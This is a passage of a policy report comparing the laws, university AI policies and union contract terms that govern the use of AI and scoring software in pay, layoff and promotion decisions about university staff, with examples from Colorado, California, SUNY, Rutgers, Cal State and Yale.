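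Colorado's threshold is between these. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, objected that this was a much lower bar than the one in California's privacy rules. The consumer groups EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay urged the state to strengthen its rules.

Under an October draft of its rules, Colorado would presume that the software had materially influenced a decision if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision was consistent with it. The employer could rebut this presumption by showing, for example, that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information.

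Crenshaw argues that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and penalizes accurate software. A careful manager will often agree with a good program, yet the university would have to prove that the manager had thought independently. An employer might even tell managers to depart from a few sound recommendations to make their review look real.

The presumption still seems justified because, as in the Uber case, only the employer can know how the review was done. A university can easily rebut it if the manager wrote down a list of names before seeing the ranking. Changing a few names afterward wouldn't rebut it for the others, since the state would apply the presumption to each person separately.

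The first draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the employer's notice to the employee to describe what the tool did and what any human reviewers did. Citing "internal standards or policies" would not be enough to explain the outcome. The rules could still change before they become final.

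### The laws compared, and one layoff

| Law | Public universities | Private nonprofits | Decisions | Main duty | Enforcer | In force, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Yes | Yes, with religious exceptions | Pay, dismissal, promotion | No discriminatory effect; notice | State agency, employees | Yes |
| California civil rights rules | Yes | Yes, with religious exceptions | Pay, dismissal, promotion | No discrimination; four-year records | State agency, employees | Yes |
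| California privacy rules | No | No | Pay, dismissal, promotion | Notice; opt-out or appeal | Privacy agency, attorney general | Compliance from January 1, 2027 |
| California inventory | California State University only | No | Employment in general | Report high-risk systems | Department of Technology collects reports | Yes |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Unclear | Yes | Pay, dismissal; promotion probably | Notice, explanation, review, records | Attorney general | From January 1, 2027 |
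| New York LOADinG Act | Unclear | No | Employment in general | Disclosure and inventory | State technology office keeps inventory | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Pay as a work term, dismissal, promotion | Oversight, logs, notice to workers | National authorities | High-risk rules from December 2, 2027 |
| Ontario's 2024 act | Yes, if the government selects them | Generally no | Not specified | Public information, risk management | Provincial government | AI provisions not known to be |

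Suppose a California State University campus and a nearby private nonprofit university buy the same software. Each uses it to rank 40 administrative staff by performance ratings and attendance, and lays off the ten lowest-ranked on June 30, 2027.

Both universities must follow the civil rights rules, and either could be liable if the attendance score penalizes people for protected medical leave. They must also keep their criteria, inputs and rankings until at least June 30, 2031. These rules don't require either university to test the ranking before using it or tell staff about it, and the state's privacy rules don't apply to either one.

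These AI-specific duties differ only in that the public campus's system belongs in the state inventory. The inventory could show that the ranking exists and what kinds of data it uses, but not why a particular person was ranked 35th. If the public campus were part of the University of California, there would be no difference in these duties.

In Illinois, both universities would have to notify their staff if the ranking counted as AI. In Colorado, the private university would have to give notice beforehand and explain each layoff by July 30. Someone ranked 35th because of a wrong attendance record could ask the university to correct the record and reconsider the layoff, but could not demand that it correct the score. The public university might have the same duties to its staff, depending on how the attorney general or a court interprets "employer".

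## What oversight have universities adopted?

The law largely lets universities decide how staff may use software, so an employee's protection often depends on the university's own rules. The published rules usually require approval before anyone adopts an AI tool, and they make a person responsible for its output. Few restrict the use of AI in decisions about employees, and hardly any give employees a way to contest the result.

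These documents also differ in how binding they are. Anyone who breaks a binding policy can face discipline, while guidance only describes good practice. A union's proposed contract article is not binding until the university agrees to it.

### Colorado's regents and president

The University of Colorado, a public system, has a short AI policy from its regents and a longer one from its president. The regents adopted Policy 13.J on April 16, 2026, according to CU Connections' *Regents approve actions to laws and policies*. An earlier draft, University of Colorado's *Policy 13.J*, covered only generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, but the adopted title refers to AI technologies in general. The draft's two paragraphs called for fairness and human oversight and directed the university to set up governance structures in a separate policy. In comments the University of Colorado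 (2026) published, a staff member objected that the draft left too much unsaid.

The University of Colorado president's policy, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), took effect on August 24 and binds students, faculty and staff on every campus. Nobody may delegate responsibility for a decision to an AI system. A tool needs review before use if it will handle university data, connect to university systems or "significantly shape decisions affecting individuals". Software that ranks staff for layoffs would need review on at least two of these grounds. The review "may include" bias but doesn't have to, and the policy leaves the procedure to the university system and its campuses.

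The president's policy doesn't bar AI from any personnel decision. Anyone who uses generative AI to help make a university decision must disclose this to "an appropriate audience". A dean who asked a chatbot whom to lay off could argue that this meant telling the provost and not the people losing their jobs. The disclosure rule probably doesn't cover departure-risk models, because they produce scores rather than text or images.

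Professors have more say than other staff. Colorado's regents give tenured and tenure-track faculty the main responsibility for recommendations on selecting and evaluating their colleagues, and the president's policy extends this to the use of AI in that work. Outside academic matters, the president and the campus chancellors have the final say. Each chancellor must appoint a campus AI committee that includes nominees of the faculty and staff governance bodies, which lets staff influence the rules but not block a tool.

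### The State University of New York

The trustees of the State University of New York (SUNY) approved a systemwide AI policy on April 30, 2026. SUNY Board of Trustees' *Minutes of a Meeting* (2026) record that the trustees waived the usual seven days' notice, spent nine minutes in closed session and finished their public business four minutes later. That looks hasty, although the resolution says that campus leaders, experts and shared-governance bodies gave considerable input beforehand. The policy applies to state-operated campuses and is only a recommendation for community colleges.

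SUNY's AI policy requires that human beings hold "ultimate accountability" for work done with AI. *SUNY's AI Policy Has Two Strategic Blind Spots*, published in the education technology newsletter On EdTech, calls this principle meaningless in practice for systems that make hundreds or thousands of small decisions that nobody reviews as they happen. The criticism applies better to an AI agent that updates readiness ratings across a succession plan than to a layoff, which somebody normally has to sign.

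The newsletter also complains that each campus decides for itself how risky a tool is, which matters more for layoffs. One campus could treat a ranking program as high-risk while another treats the same program as routine.

The guidance staff see can be simpler than the policy. SUNY Plattsburgh (2026) tells its staff that a qualified person must review AI output and remain responsible for any decision. It also says they should ask the technology office to review a new AI service before buying or adopting it. The guidance doesn't explain who would be qualified to review a ranking of colleagues.

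### An outright ban in one office

The strictest rule on employment decisions comes from SUNY's Research Foundation, a nonprofit corporation that administers research grants for the university system. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence Policy (Central Office)* (2025) bars AI from making employment decisions, including those on hiring, retention, promotion, performance management, discipline and termination. The policy took effect on December 11, 2025, and applies only to the foundation's central office, not to SUNY's campuses.

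AI may still help with routine tasks such as sorting and indexing, but it may not "generate analytical outcomes". A manager therefore couldn't ask a model to rank staff for layoffs, even as advice. It is less clear whether a summary of someone's performance file counts as an analytical outcome. The policy doesn't mention pay, but the ban covers performance management, and merit raises usually depend on performance ratings.

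The foundation defines AI broadly enough to include statistical methods and software that applies logical rules. Read literally, the definition could cover a weighted score that few people would call AI. It could even cover a program that calculates severance, which the drafters probably didn't intend. But the breadth is useful because it stops a manager from getting around the ban by replacing a language model with a cruder formula.

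Employees at the central office may not delete or alter their prompt histories. This rule would leave an investigator with much more to examine than the University of Nebraska's advice to delete chats.

### Principles and guidance at other public universities

The University of California recognized the risk to employees earlier than most. A working group's report (University of California, 2021) has a chapter on human resources that discusses recruitment and other uses. *UC Develops Principles to Guide Use of AI* (UC Tech News) lists human resources, health services, student experience and university policing among the areas where AI poses a high risk to individual rights. According to the University of California, its president adopted the group's principles and related recommendations, which include putting the principles into procurement, on October 6, 2021.

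The University of California AI Council's *Risk Assessment Guide* helps departments apply those principles when they buy, build or deploy AI for administrative work. It covers privacy, bias, security and ethical risks, and would apply to a pay or layoff tool but not to AI in research or teaching. Because California's state inventory of high-risk systems excludes the University of California, an internal assessment of this kind could be the main record that such a tool exists. But the guide is an aid to judgment and doesn't give employees a right to see the assessment.

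The University of North Carolina System Office has a web page on using ChatGPT that makes employees responsible for reviewing, verifying, editing and approving any ChatGPT output they use. It also warns that ChatGPT is not a substitute for human resources or legal review. The page, which still had a placeholder instead of a link to ChatGPT, is introductory guidance for the system's central staff and distinguishes its advice from official policy.

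One of the UNC System Office's sample prompts asks ChatGPT to find patterns and outliers in a table without drawing conclusions beyond the data. An analyst with approval to upload salaries could use it to help find people whose pay needs a closer look. This is safer than asking what someone should earn, because the analyst can check each outlier against the salary records.

Not every university AI policy covers employment. The University of Tennessee's *Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies to AI in courses and assignments, the subject state law required the trustees to address in a policy. It forbids using an AI detector's result as the only measure of a student's misconduct, but it gives no similar protection to employees whom software scores for layoffs.

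### Private universities that name employment decisions

Upper Iowa University, a private institution, approved its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Usage Policy* on May 13, 2026. The policy forbids using AI as the sole basis for decisions that directly affect individuals, including hiring, other employment decisions and discipline. Employees must use approved systems for university business and may not put personnel information into public chatbots. An exception to the rule on approved systems needs the consent of both the president and the department's representative on the President's Council.

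The "sole basis" rule would stop a system from dismissing people automatically, but it might not stop a dean from approving the system's list with little thought. A dean who read a model's ranking, glanced at the employees' job titles and then laid off the three lowest-ranked people could claim that the ranking was not the sole basis for the decision.

The *Artificial Intelligence Policy* of United States University, a private university that teaches online, also uses the "sole basis" test but adds stronger requirements. It treats AI used in employee decisions as high-impact unless the university's AI Governance Committee documents a reason not to. High-impact uses need the committee's full review, with human resources and legal specialists taking part where relevant, and a person must have the final authority. The university must reassess a tool if its model, data or purpose changes significantly.

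The policy's "accountable human" must have appropriate authority and knowledge of the subject, review the AI-supported work, and exercise independent judgment. These requirements cover most of what makes human review meaningful, but they don't guarantee the reviewer enough time.

United States University makes its most specific promises of correction and appeal to students. Its rules on matters such as admissions, financial aid and academic standing require a way to correct inaccurate data and seek human review. Under a broader principle, "other affected people" should know when AI materially supports a high-impact process and have access to established review channels. An employee could cite that principle, but would have a stronger case if the policy set a deadline and named someone to hear the appeal.

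Other private universities have focused on purchasing and data. New York Tech's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Usage Policy* (2026) requires a request form before anyone acquires an AI product, even a free one. Syracuse University's *Vendor AI Policy* requires vendors to get written consent from the university's Data Governance Committee before training their models on institutional data. The Syracuse rule could stop a vendor from training on personnel files, but it wouldn't show whether the vendor's pay recommendations were sound.

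New York Tech also tells users to consider whether AI output could be biased against a protected group, and not to rely on output that suggests bias. This is sensible, but an individual user often can't follow it, because bias may show only across dozens of recommendations. The policy doesn't assign a central office to compare them.

### The policies compared

Five of these policies bind the people they cover and can apply to personnel software:

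| Policy | Named owner | Approval before adoption | Personnel uses restricted | Human review | Notice to staff | Audit or appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Colorado | Chief information officer | Yes | None barred | Users check output | To "an appropriate audience" | None specified |
| SUNY Research Foundation | Chief information officer | Yes, even for free tools | AI may not make employment decisions | Employees check output | None specified | Prompt histories kept; no appeal |
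| Upper Iowa University | Vice president for marketing and enrollment | Yes | AI may not be the sole basis | Employees check output | On request, for official content | Tools may get periodic review; no appeal |
| United States University | AI Governance Committee | Yes | AI may not be the sole basis | Accountable person has final authority | Yes, in principle | Monitoring; review channels in principle |
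| New York Tech | Technology office | Yes, even for free tools | None | Users check accuracy and bias | Disclosure of AI-generated content | None specified |

All five have an owner, require approval and expect a person to check the output. Notice to the affected employee and a right of appeal are the rarest protections. Audits are also uncommon, and universities mostly examine a tool when approving it for use, before anyone knows how managers will respond to its recommendations.

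Human resources is not among the four individual offices named as owners. Technology staff are well placed to find out where a vendor stores salary data, but they may not notice that a layoff score penalizes parental leave. At Virginia Union University, another private university, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists an associate provost for academic affairs as the responsible contact. Respondents to EDUCAUSE's survey also seldom named human resources when asked who has authority over AI policies.

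Pay and severance mostly come under general phrases such as "employment decisions". Succession planning is even harder to fit under these phrases, because leaving someone off a list of possible deans may not involve a formal decision. The university may not consider the list until years later, when the person has no reason to connect a lost promotion with software.

Suppose a manager must cut three of 12 academic advisers and wants a language model to rank them from their performance reviews. The Research Foundation would forbid this. At Colorado, the manager could use an approved tool but would have to check its output and tell an appropriate audience about it. New York Tech would require authorization to enter the reviews, then checks for accuracy and bias.

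Upper Iowa would allow the ranking in an approved system as long as it wasn't the only basis for the layoffs. United States University would require the committee to approve this use first. Only its policy suggests that the three advisers should learn that AI played a part and have somewhere to take a complaint.

### Should a policy name particular decisions?

There are good reasons to keep an AI policy general. On EdTech criticizes SUNY's approach but acknowledges that faculty governance matters, disruption is costly and the technology changes faster than universities can respond. A detailed list of banned products would soon be out of date. A broad ban might also prevent useful work, such as a statistical check for bias in a proposed layoff list.

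These arguments apply more strongly to policies that name technologies than to policies that name decisions. Universities have long set salaries and laid people off, and will still do so when today's models are obsolete. A policy could allow software to check a layoff list for errors but forbid it to draw up the list. A laid-off employee would then have a specific rule to cite, which a commitment to "fairness" doesn't provide.

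Policies also need to define responsibility more precisely. Upper Iowa makes employees "fully responsible" for work they produce with AI. This discourages carelessness, but it may be unfair to someone whose supervisor insisted that they use the tool. Colorado's policy is better in this respect because it also makes the people and units that buy and deploy a tool responsible for complying with the rules, within the limits of their authority.

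### What trustees are told

Governing boards have received more advice about AI in general than about its use in their own personnel decisions. Beltramini's guide in *Boards and Bots*, published by the American Council of Trustees and Alumni, a nonprofit that advises college trustees, gives boards eight steps. It advises them to first find out what AI policies exist and who is responsible for them, then create a standing committee on technology, led by at least two trustees, with faculty, administrators and students as members.

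The later steps include surveying the campus, setting priorities, developing minimum policies on use and disclosure, and requiring regular reports on how they work. Beltramini warns trustees not to rely only on information from the administration. This is particularly good advice for decisions about pay and succession, because the president may have a personal interest in what the software recommends.

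The guide doesn't cover using software to set pay, dismiss employees or choose successors. A board could follow all eight steps and still let its compensation committee accept a chatbot's list of peer universities. The technology committee might never hear about it, since it doesn't handle executive pay. The two committees would need to agree on who checks such a tool. Students and professors on the technology committee shouldn't necessarily see confidential notes about possible presidents.

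Beltramini also argues that shared governance doesn't excuse a board from oversight. The guide tells boards to respect academic freedom and not to expect to set classroom rules, which addresses a worry faculty may have that oversight invites trustees to interfere in teaching. That worry hardly applies to executive pay, because the board sets it itself.

A committee of regents at the University of Minnesota, a public university, discussed AI governance on April 10, 2026. The item was for discussion only, so the committee made no decision. Its papers, *Governance & Policy Committee* (University of Minnesota Board of Regents, 2026), were supposed to include examples of what peers were doing. The slides describe general trends, such as guiding principles and advisory committees, but name no other university. They list human resources among the areas that AI affects but propose no rules for it.

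According to the slides, board members could also use AI to summarize reports and prepare briefings before meetings. The slides' questions for future discussions include who is responsible for implementing and overseeing AI, which would be worth answering before regents start using the summaries.

### Rutgers and the limits of a contract

Unlike most university policies, a union contract can give employees a right that someone outside the administration can enforce. Rutgers, a public university in New Jersey, has had disputes over the use of performance data for years. The faculty of its School of Arts and Sciences passed a resolution demanding that the university not use Academic Analytics, the database that Nebraska later used to score departments, in promotion and tenure decisions.

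The graduate faculty also passed a resolution, objecting that the database often undercounts, overcounts or misrepresents scholars' work and omits their teaching and service, Inside Higher Ed reported. Some administrators at Rutgers and elsewhere supported the product. Unlike a faculty resolution, the Rutgers faculty contract can bind the university, and it includes terms about such data. The dispute concerned a database of publications, grants and awards, not an AI model.

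Enforcing a contract can take time. Rutgers AAUP-AFT's *Full-Time Faculty and Graduate Workers Contract* lets the union take an alleged violation of one article to binding arbitration only after a final decision that the violation involves a subject the university has to negotiate. The 2022–2026 agreement on Rutgers University's website also has separate procedures for general grievances, faculty personnel grievances, and non-tenure-track faculty denied reappointment or promotion. A professor who suspects that faulty data affected a promotion therefore has to both find the error and choose the right procedure.

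The Rutgers union now wants broader protection. *Meeting the Moment* (Paris, 2026) describes a contract article that the union surveyed its members about and proposed in late April 2026. It covers faculty control over technology, freedom from surveillance, transparency and institutional accountability. Paris, who helped develop the union's position, calls the terms "common sense". The university had not agreed to them when she wrote.

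### Protection from replacement or from evaluation

Unions at the University of Pittsburgh and Pennsylvania's state universities have also sought contract terms on AI. *Professor Claude?* (Franklin, 2026) describes their aim as protection against both AI teachers and AI evaluators. The distinction matters because a contract that stops AI from replacing professors may still allow it to evaluate them. Pitt's faculty union rallied before a bargaining session on September 16, 2026, and talks were still under way the following week.

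The AFT, which represents many college employees, has drafted model terms for its local unions. The terms cover joint decisions about AI policy, job security, workload, intellectual property and a right to audit generative AI systems (AFT, 2026). An audit right could help employees challenge a faulty ranking if the union can afford a competent expert. But if it covers only generative AI, it may not apply to a departure-risk model or a weighted score. AFT's earlier *Key Principles for Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts more emphasis on teaching, privacy and intellectual property.

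The terms that unions have won are weaker than the model. The AFT lists excerpts from seven recent agreements in higher education, and none includes a right to audit an AI system or restricts its use in evaluating employees. Several create a right to talk:

- At Oregon State University, a joint committee must discuss how generative AI affects faculty working conditions, normally once a year.
- Brown University must notify its postdoctoral researchers' union of AI policies that affect working conditions and discuss them.
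- At Miami University in Ohio, a joint committee must discuss a process for reviewing AI's effect on librarians.

These committees may still be useful, because a union that learns about a new evaluation tool early can object before managers rely on it. An agreement with the Heartland Faculty Association goes further by requiring the college to disclose vendor contracts, a tool's intended functions and how it collects data if a committee asks. But the committee's role is to make recommendations about AI in teaching, grading and related matters, so the college could argue that a pay tool falls outside that role.

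Eastern Illinois University, a public institution, made the strongest promise about jobs. Its 2026 memorandum with the union says that no union-represented position will be eliminated through layoffs as a "direct result" of using generative AI. But if the university cut five of its 20 advisers because enrollment fell, and used a chatbot to choose which five, the promise might not help any of them, because the fall in enrollment would have caused the layoffs.

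The May 29, 2026, update of the AFT's toolkit still quotes the duty of reasonable care from Colorado's 2024 AI act, although the governor had signed the act's replacement two weeks earlier. A local union that copied the passage into its proposal would be relying on a duty the state had dropped.

Employees outside the United States are asking for similar protections. The Tertiary Education Union's *TEU Auckland university members claim for AI protections in bargaining* (2026) describes claims by staff at the University of Auckland in New Zealand for agreed principles and a role in designing the AI systems the university brings in. The union says management announced at a meeting that the university would embrace AI, without consulting staff or planning properly. The union's statement doesn't mention pay or evaluation systems, but staff who helped design one could point out missing duties or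 bad data before it produced a score.

### The California State University dispute

Employees at California State University (Cal State) are fighting over whether the university must negotiate about AI. In February 2025, the university announced it would provide ChatGPT to students, faculty and staff across its campuses. AAUP's *Cal State's War on Working-Class Education*, written by two Cal State professors who oppose the plan, reports that the university paid OpenAI $16.9 million for 18 months of access.

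The California Faculty Association, the professors' union, demanded talks on how the plan would affect workload, assignments and jobs. The university refused, saying it had no duty to meet with the union. It defends the plan by arguing that graduates need AI skills to find work and that withholding the tools would be a disservice to them.

The union filed an unfair practice charge in April 2025, and the state's Public Employment Relations Board issued a complaint against the university in January 2026. A complaint sends the case forward without deciding it, although the article presents it as a sign that the union is right. The two sides failed to settle on March 11, which left the case for a formal hearing before an administrative law judge. A separate charge accuses the university of trying to impose bots for faculty and union work at its Sacramento campus.

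The main dispute is about a general chatbot, not software that decides anyone's pay. If the university has to bargain over the chatbot, it would struggle to argue that it can introduce a program for evaluating professors without bargaining, because evaluations affect working conditions much more directly. If the university wins because the chatbot is optional and its effects are speculative, the union could still argue that a mandatory rating system is different.

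The union also proposed contract articles on AI in November 2025 and backed a bill to bar Cal State from replacing faculty with generative AI. The bill was close to reaching the governor's desk in June 2026, according to CalMatters' *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* (2026), which also noted few examples of the university trying to replace faculty this way. Like Eastern Illinois's promise, a ban on replacement would not necessarily stop the university from using AI to evaluate faculty or choose whom to lay off.

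### Yale's clerical workers

Local 34-UNITE HERE, the union for clerical and technical staff at Yale, a private university, claims in *Artificial University* that Yale violated a legal duty to consult these workers when it introduced AI. This is the union's conclusion, not a ruling by an arbitrator or a court. According to the union, Yale says that using AI is not mandatory.

The union represents 3,933 workers. In a March 2025 survey, 719 of the 2,455 who responded (29%) said their department used AI or automation. Some of the rest may have used AI without knowing it. The report includes workers' accounts of pressure from managers, which weaken Yale's position if accurate. One fundraising employee described AI use as a "non-negotiable" part of the job by April 2025.

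Dana Greene, an administrative assistant in the School of Public Health, said her manager encouraged her to ask Clarity, Yale's own AI tool, about travel policies before asking the manager. The union asks who would be responsible if a wrong answer from Clarity led a worker to make a costly mistake. Such a mistake could also involve severance. If an administrative assistant told a departing employee to expect ten weeks' pay because the tool got the policy wrong, she would be at fault under a rule that staff are fully responsible for AI-assisted work, even if a manager had told her to use the tool.

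Some of the changes could later affect pay and layoffs. Another fundraising employee, Tamera Sternberger, said that her managers now use AI for almost all the drafting she once did, while she handles event logistics. If the university reclassified her job based on her remaining duties, the new pay range might be lower. A reviewer who saw only her current output might also conclude that she contributes less, even though her managers took the writing away. The union doesn't report that either has happened.

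The union expects AI to reduce its membership mainly through what it calls "passive automation", in which Yale leaves posts empty after people quit or retire. A promise not to lay anyone off because of AI wouldn't prevent this. The report says membership has started to shrink fast, but that alone doesn't show AI is the cause, because a university may also leave posts empty to save money. *Yale labor unions push for AI protections* (Glesby, 2026) reports that several Yale unions were seeking protections by October 2026.

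### Have these measures changed any decisions?

There is no publicly known case in which one of these policies, guides or contract terms changed someone's pay, severance, layoff or place in a succession plan. The AFT's list of contract wins includes the terms unions obtained, but not what happened afterward. The universities also haven't published figures on how many personnel tools their reviewers rejected or how many employees got a recommendation corrected.

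This doesn't prove that the measures have failed. Most of the policies took effect in late 2025 or 2026, and universities usually keep personnel cases confidential. A rule can also work without leaving a record, for example if a manager at the Research Foundation reads the ban and never asks a model to rank anyone, though a rule that everyone ignores would leave no record either.

The clearest changes so far came from a lawsuit that won Houston's schoolteachers limits on secret scores, and from industrial action at Liverpool that helped save jobs managers had put at risk using research metrics. An employee who can rely only on a university's AI policy may have to complain to the same administration that approved the tool.
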